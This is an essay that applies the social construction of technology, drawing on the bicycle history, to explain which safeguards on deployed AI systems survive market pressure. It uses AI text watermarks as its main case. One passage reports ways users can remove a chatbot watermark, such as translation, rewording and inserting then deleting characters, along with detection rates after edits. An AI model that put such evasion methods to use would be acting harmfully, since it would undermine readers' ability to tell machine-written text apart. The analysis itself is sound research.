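# Mapping the social groups around AI safeguards: does it explain which ones survive in the market?

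## Where the method comes from, and what it would mean to apply it to AI safeguards

The social construction of technology, or SCOT, is a method that sociologists and historians use to explain why a technology took the form it did. A researcher who uses it starts by asking which groups dealt with the technology, what each group took it to be, and whose view won, rather than which design was best. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the method in 1984, with the bicycle as their main example.

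Companies now release AI systems to the public with safeguards built in or added around them. Here, a safeguard is any feature, rule or commitment meant to reduce the harm a deployed system does. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, or a coding agent asks before it deletes a folder. Companies keep some safeguards for years. They loosen others, reserve them for certain customers or remove them, and in many cases no law dictates the choice.

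The question is whether a SCOT map of the groups around a safeguard explains, or even predicts, which safeguards last under commercial pressure. The main groups are the users, the staff who build the product, the staff who sell it and the journalists who write about it. Commercial pressure means a safeguard's effect on usage, sales, cost and competition, and excludes legal compulsion. No published study seems to have tested this question directly, so any answer has to combine studies of separate groups with inference about how the groups interact.

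### From the sociology of science to the bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, started from research on how scientists settle disputes. The sociologist David Bloor had argued that true and false scientific beliefs need the same kind of explanation. For example, physicists accept X-rays and reject N-rays, a supposed form of radiation from the early twentieth century. Under Bloor's rule, the fact that X-rays exist is not enough to explain how people came to believe in them.

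Pinch and Bijker's scientific example concerns the Sun. In 1975 Henry Hill, a physicist at the University of Arizona, made measurements that seemed to show the Sun oscillating at several frequencies. By 1978 six other groups had looked for the oscillations and reported negative results. These groups had used different techniques, and comparing the results required theoretical assumptions about the Sun's outer layers. Hill said those assumptions were at fault. The negative results counted heavily against him, but he could still dispute them. Pinch and Bijker called this room to interpret the same thing differently "interpretive flexibility", and they argued that machines have it too.

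For machines, Bloor's rule means that "it worked" cannot explain why a design succeeded. UMSL's *The Social Construction of Technology*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, treats success as a result that needs explaining, because what counts as working depends on who is judging. Likewise, if a company keeps one content filter and drops another, it is not enough to say that the first was effective, because somebody chose the test of effectiveness. A member of the safety staff might count blocked attacks, while a product manager might count abandoned conversations.

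### One bicycle, several machines

The founding case centres on the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, known to its riders as the Ordinary and later nicknamed the "penny-farthing". Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. A 52-inch wheel covers about 4.1 metres per turn, and a 40-inch wheel only about 3.2. A rider who wanted speed therefore wanted the largest wheel his legs could span. But a larger wheel sat him high above the road and almost over the front axle, where a stone or a rut could throw him head first.

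The bicycle was a commercial product with a large trade behind it. Norcliffe's *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry* counts 14 cycle makers in the English city by 1880, and quotes an 1881 local directory as saying that more than 2,500 machines left Coventry every month in the busy season. So customers and manufacturers did much to determine which designs survived, and that makes the case useful for a question about markets.

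Pinch and Bijker's central concept is the relevant social group, which is a set of people or organisations, formally organised or not, whose members all attach the same meanings to a given artefact. They quote a description of the Ordinary's riders as "young men of means and nerve". These men rode for sport. The machine's height was part of its appeal to them, and they saw no need for a safer but slower one.

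Convention kept women off the Ordinary, which they could hardly have ridden in a long skirt anyway, but allowed them to ride tricycles. A magazine advice column of 1885 told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on a Sunday. Yet manufacturers saw women as customers before many of them rode bicycles. A reviewer at the 1890 Stanley Exhibition, the annual trade show, remarked on the number of low-wheeled bicycles adapted for ladies. Pinch and Bijker treat women cyclists as a separate group because their needs help to explain parts of the design. They do not recommend routinely splitting users by sex, and say they would not expect it to help with fluorescent lamps.

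Their map also includes people who never bought or wanted a bicycle. The Reverend L. Meadows White, who toured by cycle, wrote of stones, and of people thrusting sticks into his wheels and throwing caps into the machinery, most often when he passed through a village just after school closed. These anti-cyclists saw the bicycle as a nuisance. They belong on the map because the machine meant something to them and they acted on that meaning.

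After identifying the groups, the researcher lists the problems each group has with the artefact and the proposed solutions to each problem. Pinch and Bijker insist that a problem exists only where some group has it. The resulting map shows conflicts that a history of inventions tends to hide. For the bicycle, the demand for speed conflicted with the demand for safety. Two solutions to the safety problem also competed with each other: a modified high-wheeler, known as a "safety ordinary", and a machine with low wheels. People also disagreed on moral grounds about whether a woman on a high-wheeler should wear skirts or trousers. Some solutions lay outside engineering. Rival makers took patent disputes to court, and a change in attitudes to trousers could settle the dispute over women's clothing, which no change to the frame could do.

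### Why the safety bicycle took nineteen years

A conventional history dates the safety bicycle to 1884 and traces a line from the high-wheeler through the low-wheeled Lawson's Bicyclette to the modern bicycle. The period's other designs appear as amusing dead ends. Pinch and Bijker object that nobody at the time could have seen this sequence. Some of the safety ordinaries, a family that included the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879, sold, while Lawson's Bicyclette, the supposed ancestor, failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker propose instead an alternation of variation and selection, in which several designs coexist and none is guaranteed to last.

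They therefore describe the safety bicycle as a process that ran from 1879 to 1898. At the start, people saw many two- and three-wheelers, including Lawson's machine, which the authors call "crocodile-like". By the end, "safety bicycle" meant low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and nobody needed to spell these details out. The authors call this gradual settling stabilisation, and it can happen at different speeds in different groups. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes SCOT's question as how one of many artefacts with an equal claim to the name came to be "the bicycle" while people abandoned the rest.

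The length of the process matters when applying the method to AI. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such systems to a mass public, came out in November 2022, four years ago. The bicycle's process took nineteen years. Four years in, in 1883, a sensible observer would have written off the low-wheeled design because of the poor sales of Lawson's Bicyclette. A safeguard that users dislike and that a company has just withdrawn may be in the same position, or it may be finished. We can't tell which from a map drawn in the middle of the process.

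### Two ways for a dispute to end

Closure occurs when the groups consider a dispute about an artefact settled. Pinch and Bijker describe two ways this can happen and illustrate both with the bicycle.

The first is rhetorical closure, in which someone declares the problem solved and the relevant groups accept it. The example is an advertisement for the Facile that promised "almost absolute safety". The Facile was a safety ordinary, a lower and milder version of a machine whose dangers everyone knew, with the same general layout. Closure depends on whether the public came to regard the safety problem as solved, and an advertisement can change that without changing the actual rate of falls.

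In closure by redefinition, people come to see the artefact as the answer to a different problem. The example here is the air tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop patented in 1888 after trying it on his son's tricycle. He offered it as a cure for vibration, which particularly troubled riders of low-wheeled bicycles. According to UMSL's summary of the case, few people liked it. Engineers found it impractical, many people thought it ugly, and some saw a new danger because the wheels could slip sideways. Sporting cyclists had little interest in vibration anyway.

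Then riders began to win races on air tyres. According to Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre*, Willie Hume, captain of a Belfast cycling club, used them to win all four events at the Queens College Sports on 18 May 1889, and later all but one of the cycling events at a meeting in Liverpool. The following year R. J. Mecredy won every national championship for safety bicycles on them. Sporting cyclists had dismissed the air tyre as a comfort, but they cared about speed. No one won the argument over vibration, but it stopped mattering because the tyre now had a second use that this influential group wanted.

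### What this suggests about safeguards

The air tyre suggests the hypothesis that a safeguard may survive because some group values it for something other than safety. Pinch and Bijker do not state it this way, and the tyre is an imperfect example because nobody designed it as a safety device. The safety feature was the low frame, which put the rider closer to the ground, so a fall did less damage. The tyre gave people who were indifferent to safety a reason to want a bicycle that was also safer.

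To see how this mechanism could apply to AI, suppose that a developer fits a chatbot with a filter against abusive replies, and a retailer licenses the chatbot to answer customers. The developer's safety staff want the filter to protect the people who use the chatbot, while the retailer wants it to protect the brand. Because the retailer pays, the filter is more likely to survive than if only the safety staff wanted it. But the retailer wants to stop embarrassing replies, so over several revisions the filter may become better at stopping those and worse at stopping replies that are harmful but unlikely to attract publicity. A safeguard can therefore survive while providing less of the protection that justified it.

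The hypothesis also implies that a safeguard should be among the first to go if only the safety staff have any use for it and it loses the company users or money. Rhetorical closure makes this easier, because a company that has persuaded its customers that a danger is under control can weaken the safeguard that the claim relies on without reopening the dispute.

Bicycles and AI safeguards differ in ways that limit the comparison. The rider of a high-wheeler mostly endangered himself, but many AI safeguards protect people who are not customers, such as the possible victims of an attack that a user wants help planning. These people cannot influence the company by refusing to buy. A buyer in 1885 could also see how high the saddle was, whereas few users can inspect a filter or know that a company has altered it. A manufacturer could not alter a bicycle it had already sold, but an AI company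 can change a safeguard for all its users overnight, so closure around a safeguard is probably easier to undo than closure around a bicycle frame.

### How much weight the bicycle can bear

Pinch and Bijker developed the model from a series of case studies and warned against forcing the evidence to fit it. They called its function "primarily heuristic", meaning that it helps a researcher notice what matters. They still aimed to explain, and argued that the model already does more than describe. But they knew how the bicycle's history turned out before they mapped the groups involved, and their procedure gives a researcher in the middle of a dispute no way to predict which group will prevail.

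Bicycle historians have attacked the story itself. Nick Clayton, who edited the cycling history journal *The Boneshaker*, opened a 1999 conference in Nijmegen with a paper called "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie, who edited the published proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, report that he found "many serious historical inaccuracies" in Bijker's account and call his exposure of them devastating. They were cycling historians themselves and clearly enjoyed seeing one of their own challenge a professor. Clayton took the objection to a wider audience in 2002 with "SCOT: Does It Answer?" in the journal *Technology and Culture*. Bijker and Pinch replied in the same issue with "SCOT Answers, Other Questions". Their defence, as the title suggests, is that they used the bicycle as material for a theory of technical change, and that a theory can hold even if the case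 that first illustrated it contains mistakes.

That defence is reasonable when the method is used as a list of things to look for. It protects the hypothesis about safeguards much less, because the hypothesis depends on one explanation of why the safe design won, and the history of the 1880s is consistent with at least two others. The Rover safety of the mid-1880s was already fast on solid tyres, and its promoters advertised its speed as much as its safety. The low-wheeled machine may therefore have won over many sporting riders before the air tyre arrived, in which case the tyre completed a change that was already under way. In this account, the safe design still spread because it was also fast.

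The other alternative is a greater threat to the hypothesis. The safety bicycle opened cycling to women, older riders and people who just wanted to get to work, who together far outnumbered the athletic young men. On this reading, safety itself sold the bicycle to customers whom the old design had shut out. An AI safeguard would then survive when it brings in buyers who would otherwise stay away, without needing a second meaning, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis. The modern counterpart would be hospitals or schools that will not adopt an unprotected chatbot. Both mechanisms could operate at once in different markets, and telling them apart requires evidence of why each group wanted what it did.

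Norcliffe, a geographer who accepts that users shape technology, argues that SCOT's concepts are so general that they fit almost any case, which makes a poor application hard to refute. Better historical research would not solve this problem. Whether a company keeps or drops an AI safeguard, an analyst can always find a group whose view of it matches the outcome. The map is useful only if someone writes down the groups and what the safeguard means to each before the outcome is known, or shows that the same reading would not have fit the opposite outcome.

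Norcliffe also doubts that the process normally ends in closure. The bicycle still means one thing in the United States and another in China, and such differences may be permanent. An AI safeguard could likewise have a settled meaning among business customers while private users never stop disagreeing about it. He adds that inventors usually matter more in a young industry and consumers more in a mature one. If so, the developers' own staff would have an unusually large say over AI safeguards at present. The article *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) criticises the method for neglecting power, and finds that SCOT has shed little light on how social structures influence technology.

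### The main kinds of AI safeguard

The bicycle was one object that every group could walk around and look at. Safeguards in deployed AI systems come in several forms. Some sit inside the model and some in the surrounding software, while others exist only as text on a company's website. A user may run into one form every day and never learn that another exists, which affects how many groups can attach any meaning to it. The main kinds are these:

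- Trained refusals: the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help in building a weapon, so that the refusal comes from the model itself.
- Input and output filters: separate software, often a smaller AI model, screens what the user types or what the system produces, and blocks what it classes as harmful.
- Age limits: the company bars users below a certain age or gives them a restricted version, and relies on a stated birth date, an estimate from behaviour or an identity check.
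- Usage policies: the terms of service forbid certain uses, and the company enforces them by warning customers or closing their accounts.
- Approval prompts: an AI agent that can act on a computer stops and asks the user before a risky step, such as deleting files or making a payment.
- Labels: a visible notice or a hidden watermark tells people that they are dealing with an AI system or with material that one produced.
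- Published commitments: the company states in public what it will do, for example that it will test each new model for dangerous abilities and hold back any model that fails.

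## Setting up the map: the safeguard, the outcome and the groups

None of these seven kinds of safeguard is narrow enough to map. A company can loosen a chatbot's refusals on medical questions while tightening its refusals on weapons, and then nobody can say whether "trained refusals" survived. An analyst has to choose one specific safeguard, set rules for recording what happens to it, and find the groups that have a stake in it.

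If the case is still running, the analyst lists the groups first and records the outcome when the case ends. In a past case everyone knows the outcome, so it helps if one person codes it and another, who has not seen the coding, lists the groups.

### Step one: choose a safeguard narrow enough to have an outcome

A usable description names a product and something anyone can check. "Safety" is not usable because it does neither. "The coding agent asks before it deletes a file" is usable because anyone with the agent can give it a file to delete and watch what happens. "The chatbot refuses requests of type X" is also usable if the analyst writes down a set of such requests at the start and keeps using the same ones.

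Even a narrowly described safeguard can be defined in more than one way. OpenAI developed a watermark for text from its chatbot ChatGPT, a hidden pattern in the choice of words that a matching detector can find. One analyst might define this safeguard as "ChatGPT's text carries a mark", and another as "a reader can find out whether ChatGPT wrote a text", which also requires a detector that the reader is allowed to use. The mark alone could satisfy a regulator, but a teacher would need the detector too. The two definitions now lead to different outcomes, so the analyst should write down which one is used and whose it is.

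### Step two: fix the window and code the result

The time window needs a start date and an end date, chosen before anyone looks at the result. Without them an analyst can stop the clock at whichever moment suits the argument. At the end of the window the safeguard gets one of six codes:

- Kept: the safeguard is in place for all customers and does at least as much as before.
- Kept for some customers only: the company provides it in some countries, price tiers or contracts and not in others.
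- Replaced: the company has removed it, and a different measure now does the same job.
- Weakened: every customer still has it, but it covers less or lets more through.
- Dropped: the company has removed it and put nothing in its place.
- Never shipped: the company had a working version, but no customer received it.

The last code requires evidence of a working version, since otherwise every idea raised in a meeting would count as a lost safeguard. A safeguard that first appears during the window counts as "kept" if it is in place at the end.

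The cause of each outcome goes in a separate column, as market, law or technical failure, and a case can have more than one cause. A result that the law compelled is not evidence about market selection, even if it fits the map. An entry of "technical failure" should also name whoever judged that the safeguard had failed.

### OpenAI's text watermark, from 2023 to 2026

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of likely candidates. A watermark slightly biases these choices according to a hidden rule. No single word reveals the rule, but over a few hundred words the bias adds up to a pattern that a detector can distinguish from chance.

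By August 2024, OpenAI's staff had debated such a system for about two years, and it had been ready for about one, according to The Decoder (2024), which drew on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. A survey the company commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by Willison (2024). But almost 30% of ChatGPT users told the company they would use the service less if it introduced watermarking, according to Search Engine Journal. These answers need not conflict, because a person can want to know whether other people's writing comes from a machine and still not want their own use of one to be detectable.

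For a window that closes in August 2024, the outcome is "never shipped". The cause is harder to code. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said that the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but that users could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, but it did not mention losing users. The cause column should therefore list both technical failure, based on OpenAI's explanation, and the market, based on the leaked survey.

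The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), systems that reach the market after 2 August 2026 must comply from the start, and older ones had until 2 December. On 5 October OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the plan as a response to the Act. A note of the same date, added to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), says the extension to text in the EU is "to comply with the EU AI Act".

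*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible ChatGPT users in the EU were to get the watermark by default over the following weeks. ChatGPT's text stays unmarked elsewhere. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default.

OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, may not be the system the company had ready in 2023, but it has similar weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of roughly 150 words and about 95% of passages of roughly 300. It did much worse on mathematics, where writers have less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

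So OpenAI planned to release a watermark that a determined user can still remove. That weakness was not enough to prevent a release once the law required one. OpenAI's reasons in 2024 may still have been sincere, because a law can make a company release something it considers poor.

### Separating the law from the company's choice

The Act explains why ChatGPT's text carries a mark in the EU, but not why OpenAI limited the mark to the EU. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer subject to the same law, marks text worldwide in new Claude models launched from 2 August. The law required this marking only in the EU, and Anthropic chose to extend it, although the headline of Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) attributes the worldwide marking to the rules.

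Part of the reason may be that Claude's watermark adds no delay or charge, as InfoQ (2026) reports, so Anthropic may have found it simpler to run one system everywhere. OpenAI had survey evidence that users might leave. Both explanations are guesses, but they concern the part of the outcome that a map of groups could explain.

A company can also go beyond the law unintentionally. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude marks even text that it has only proofread, which the Act exempts. The watermark works as the model picks its words, so it probably can't distinguish correcting someone's letter from starting a new one. The extra marking is then a side effect, and an analyst would be wrong to code it as a sign of Anthropic's zeal.

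Users noticed Claude's watermark. Many people were upset about it, according to Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), even though Google had apparently already been doing something similar with its Gemini models. The argument intensified after Anthropic published details of how its watermark works. The users' anger is weaker evidence of market pressure than cancelled subscriptions would be.

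Business customers may see the watermark differently, as something they need from a supplier. WSGR Data Advisor notes that companies selling products based on another firm's model will often need that firm's help to comply with the marking rules. As with the air tyre, a group with little interest in the original problem gains its own reason to want the device. But here the law created that reason, so the case only weakly supports the hypothesis.

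Under the teacher's definition, very little has changed. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms, though it offers the public a tool for checking images and audio. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to check text (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

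The coding below assumes that OpenAI completed its European rollout as announced.

| Safeguard | Window | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text carries a mark | April 2023 to August 2024 | Never shipped | Market (leaked survey); technical failure (OpenAI's account) |
| ChatGPT's text carries a mark | August 2024 to December 2026 | Kept for some customers only | Law in the EU; company's choice elsewhere, perhaps for market reasons |
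| Any reader can check a text for ChatGPT's mark | August 2024 to December 2026 | Never shipped | Technical failure (OpenAI's account) |
| New Claude models' text carries a mark | August to December 2026 | Kept | Law in the EU; company's choice elsewhere |

The two rows on ChatGPT's mark describe the same safeguard. In August 2024, an analyst could have explained the case simply as a company giving in to its users. Two years later, the explanation also has to include a regulator. Any prediction from the map therefore needs a date and a statement of what the analyst assumes about the law.

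### Coding a safeguard that exists on paper

Outsiders can judge whether a company has kept a published commitment, such as a promise to publish its safety tests, from what it discloses but not from using its product. An index can count these disclosures. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team at Stanford University has run since 2023. It scores companies that build large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators, each covering a piece of information that a company might make public.

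The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This fall alone does not justify coding the whole industry as "weakened", because the team had changed the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition adds indicators and sets a higher bar for several old ones. It also covers 13 companies, four of them for the first time. Two of the newcomers, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored around 30, so the average would have dropped somewhat even if none of the older companies had withdrawn any documents.

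Following one company at a time avoids the problem of the newcomers. Stanford HAI reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. The harder test probably explains some of the drop, but not necessarily all of it, since IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, averaged 81 on the same test. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the index team scored considerably higher, so a low score may mean that a company stopped helping the team rather than that it took down information.

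The safest way to use the index is to ignore the totals and check one indicator for one company. The analyst picks an indicator whose wording did not change and a company that appears in both editions, then checks whether the information is still public. If it isn't, the analyst codes the disclosure as "dropped". The safeguard it described needs its own line, because a company can stop publishing its filter test results and still run the filter.

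The index also contains a hint about causes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the exact middle in 2025. The index team suggests that these companies share an incentive not to score badly but have little reason to stand out. This is roughly what one would expect if bad publicity harms a company and few customers choose a model for its transparency. But in its summary, Stanford HAI puts more weight on each company's own priorities than on incentives across the industry, and the wide range of scores supports that view. An index can show where disclosure changed, but other evidence is needed to find out who wanted the change.

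### Step three: find the groups

Bijker's *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995) gives two rules, "roll a snowball" and "follow the actors", for finding the relevant social groups, meaning those whose members share a view of what the artefact is.

Rolling a snowball means interviewing a few people who were clearly involved with the artefact and asking them which other groups matter. The researcher then asks members of those groups the same question, and stops when no new names come up. Following the actors means accepting the divisions that these people use themselves. If a company's safety staff talk about "the growth team" as a separate party with different aims, the researcher lists it as a group, regardless of the organisation chart.

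*Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* (Prell, 2009) used this approach to study Connected Kids, an online guide to youth services in Troy, New York. Prell interviewed 37 people directly involved. The project began in 1999, when an official asked two university professors whether software could help local youth organisations coordinate. The city had by then closed its Youth Bureau. The official hoped to save the city money by avoiding duplicate services, while the professors were interested in the project as research.

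Funders then became involved. One foundation wanted to see a prototype before it would pay. 3Com, a maker of networking equipment, was offering equipment for municipal networks, so the team changed the project's name from Youth Online to Connected Kids to emphasize networking. The National Science Foundation later awarded $900,000 over three years. Prell concluded that access to resources was critical in setting the project's direction. A researcher who asked only about designers and users would have missed the groups that prompted the prototype and the new name. A study of an AI safeguard would benefit from asking every interviewee who pays for it and who could stop paying.

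AI companies often won't let outsiders interview their staff, so much of the work must rely on documents. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* recommends looking for actors who mention the artefact in the same way. To do this, the analyst copies out every sentence describing what the safeguard is, what it does or what harm it could cause, notes who wrote it, and sorts the sentences by meaning.

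With the text watermark, one pile would hold sentences about compliance, from OpenAI's October announcement and the lawyers' guide to the marking rules. A second would treat the watermark as a way for readers to find out what they are reading, which is how Aaronson and most of the people in the worldwide survey see it. A third would treat it as a mark of shame for the person who used the tool. This pile would include Techdirt's headline, which calls the watermark a scarlet letter, and OpenAI's concern in 2024 about stigma for non-native speakers.

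OpenAI therefore appears in two piles. Either different people inside the company see the watermark differently, or the company's view changed between 2024 and 2026. We can't tell which from the documents. They were also written for an audience, so sorting them shows which meanings a group is willing to state in public. A product manager's fear of losing users is more likely to appear in a leaked survey than in an announcement.

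### People the snowball never reaches

Klein and Kleinman, whose 2002 article criticised SCOT for neglecting power, doubt that snowballing ever gives a complete list of groups. They compare two histories of the same bicycle. Pinch and Bijker's original account relied mainly on two groups of potential riders. Bijker's book, published eleven years later, gives manufacturers a larger part and also covers Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. The later list is longer, but the method does not show that it is complete or that the extra groups improve the explanation.

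Klein and Kleinman's more serious objection is that a snowball sample, which passes from one participant to the next, may never reach a group that others kept from taking part. The reason for the group's absence then stays hidden too. They draw on earlier critics. The political theorist Langdon Winner saw in SCOT a pluralist view of society, which assumes that all the groups that matter are present. Stewart Russell argued that some "groups" are a mixed collection of people for whom someone else claims to speak. Bijker advised researchers to use their judgement about whom to include. Klein and Kleinman reply that judgement does not help much with a group the researcher has never heard of.

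This problem arises in practice with the watermark. Non-native English speakers appear in the documents only because OpenAI expressed concern on their behalf. Some of them may fear the stigma. Others may want a reliable detector, because teachers already suspect them and a negative result would help. Mapping them as opponents of watermarking would mean relying on the company's account of their views.

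The groups also include people who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI reports its detection figures at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. If a university ran 10,000 honestly written essays through a detector with that rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The students who wrote them would not be customers, and a snowball sample that started inside OpenAI might reach them only through a teacher.

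Somebody who reads a fake product review written by a chatbot is further away still. This reader doesn't know that a machine wrote it and may never have heard of watermarks, but would lose something if the watermark disappeared. Extending the snowball sample wouldn't help, because according to the *Heuristics* text, a group is relevant when it explicitly gives the artefact a meaning, and this reader doesn't. A map that followed this definition strictly would therefore omit some of the people who have the most to lose.

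Klein and Kleinman propose starting from categories that earlier research has found useful and then seeing what doesn't fit. The communication scholar Lee Humphreys offered a suitable set in 2005, when she sorted relevant social groups by the kind of stake they hold into producers, advocates, users and bystanders. She compared the groups by their activities and resources. Producers make and sell the artefact, users use it, and advocates try to influence what happens to it. Bystanders do none of these things but are still affected by it.

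The analyst can do the snowball sampling first and then check its results against the four categories. If the bystander category is empty, the analyst should find out why. The safeguard may affect nobody outside the sale, or the interviewees may not have thought of the people it does affect. In the second case, the analyst should add those people to the map and note that they are affected but had no say in the decision.

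### A draft roster for AI safeguards

López del Castillo (2024) has already drawn a SCOT map of generative AI in *Inteligencia artificial generativa*, covering developers, investors, employers, workers and governments. The large developers see the technology as another service that can extend their dominance. Investors hope for a quick return, usually within ten years, and could bring on a slump if they pull out. Employers see a way to cut labour costs, which makes the technology a threat to many workers. Governments worry about ethics and the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. He concludes that generative AI is still in the phase of interpretive flexibility, in which each group is still deciding what the technology is.

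This finding fits 2023, when he wrote the article, but he would have found it hard to reach any other, because an artefact as broad as "generative AI" will probably always mean different things to an employer and to the worker it might replace. His list also has no separate place for journalists or for people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. That may be reasonable when the question is why jobs change, but a study of why a chatbot stopped refusing a certain request would almost certainly need both groups.

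"Users" and "producers" are too broad. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* offers a practical rule for splitting them. Early Californian mountain bikes had frames that suited fast descents but made climbing difficult. Riders in the logging country of the American Northwest needed steeper frame angles to get over small logs. Both were mountain bikers, and only their disagreement over the frame showed that they were two groups. Likewise, an analyst should split AI users when a change to the safeguard would please some and annoy others, and otherwise leave them together.

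The roster below applies the rule to the text watermark. Most of the meanings are hypotheses for an analyst to check.

| Group | What a text watermark may be to them | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose writing others judge, such as students and employees | A risk of exposure | Surveys, cancellations |
| Users who write for themselves | Of little interest, or an intrusion | Usage figures, forums |
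| Users who want to deceive | An obstacle to remove | Abuse reports, removal tools |
| Developers and firms that build on the model | A way to meet their own legal duties | API settings, contracts |
| Safety staff | A means of tracing misuse | Research papers, former staff |
| Product staff | A possible loss of users | Internal surveys, launch decisions |
| Sales staff | A selling point or an awkward question | Sales material, tenders |
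| Executives | A legal duty and a risk to reputation | Announcements, testimony |
| Journalists and campaigners | A story about honesty, or about surveillance | Coverage, open letters |
| Regulators | Evidence that a company complies | Codes of practice, enforcement |
| Insurers | A sign of lower or higher liability | Policy terms, exclusions |
| Investors | A cost, or protection against a fine | Filings, investor calls |
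| Bystanders, such as deceived readers and wrongly accused writers | Often nothing, until something goes wrong | Complaints, court cases, direct interviews |

Insurers and investors are easy to overlook because they rarely comment on a particular filter or label, but they can still matter. An insurer that refuses to cover a company without a certain safeguard gives that company a reason to keep it, even if every user dislikes it. Whoever draws the map has to check whether insurers do this for AI, and takes them off the list of groups if their policy terms never mention the safeguard. Bystanders stay on the list even if they have said nothing.

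The list of groups also has to change with the safeguard. For an agent's approval prompts, the students and the deceived readers would drop off the list, and the main split would probably be between people who supervise the agent closely and people who want to leave it running overnight.

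## Reading the users: what they say they want and what they reward

Most of the user entries in the watermark roster are guesses. To replace them with evidence, an analyst has to decide what shows a user's view of a safeguard. The two obvious measures, what users say they want and what they reward, often conflict. People tell pollsters that they want firm rules for AI, but when a chatbot refuses a request, users mostly prefer one that answers.

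A map therefore needs two columns for each group of users, one for stated preference and one for observed choice. Stated preference covers what people tell a researcher, including what they say they would do. It includes the ChatGPT users who told OpenAI that a watermark would make them use it less, because nobody observed whether they did. Observed choice covers what people do, such as voting for one answer over another, sending a further message, paying or cancelling. The first column is easier to fill. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys.

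### What people tell pollsters

American polls on AI agree unusually closely. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published in October 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

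Telling voters that stricter AI regulation could hurt the country does not seem to change their support for it much. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when warned that the United States might lose its lead in AI.

People who use AI give these answers too. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from the previous December, and that the heaviest users of AI share this view. Gallup (2026) notes that the youngest adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it. So the gap between the two columns probably exists within individual people, not just between users and non-users.

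None of these polls measures whether people would accept a safeguard that inconveniences them directly, such as a chatbot refusing to answer their harmless question. Accepting slower national progress has no such immediate effect on them. A more useful question would be whether people would accept a chatbot that wrongly refuses one harmless request in fifty if it also refused nearly everyone who wanted help with a crime.

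People can also want a rule and buy a product that lacks it without being inconsistent, just as a driver can support a lower speed limit and still keep up with the traffic. A rule would bind every AI company, but a person who chooses a stricter chatbot bears the inconvenience alone and doesn't change anyone else's chatbot. The polls may therefore be a better guide to legislation than to sales. The text watermark, which was popular in OpenAI's survey but released only under European law, fits this pattern.

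### What users would pay for protection

Asking people to choose between priced products makes them weigh cost more directly. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports an experiment in which each respondent made six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price and in whether staff read users' conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. This random variation lets the researchers estimate what each feature is worth to respondents in dollars.

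Respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Price was still the main reason for 38% of the choices. The largest of these sums is a problem for anyone hoping that users will pay for safety, because human review can help companies catch misuse and safety staff may regard it as a safeguard.

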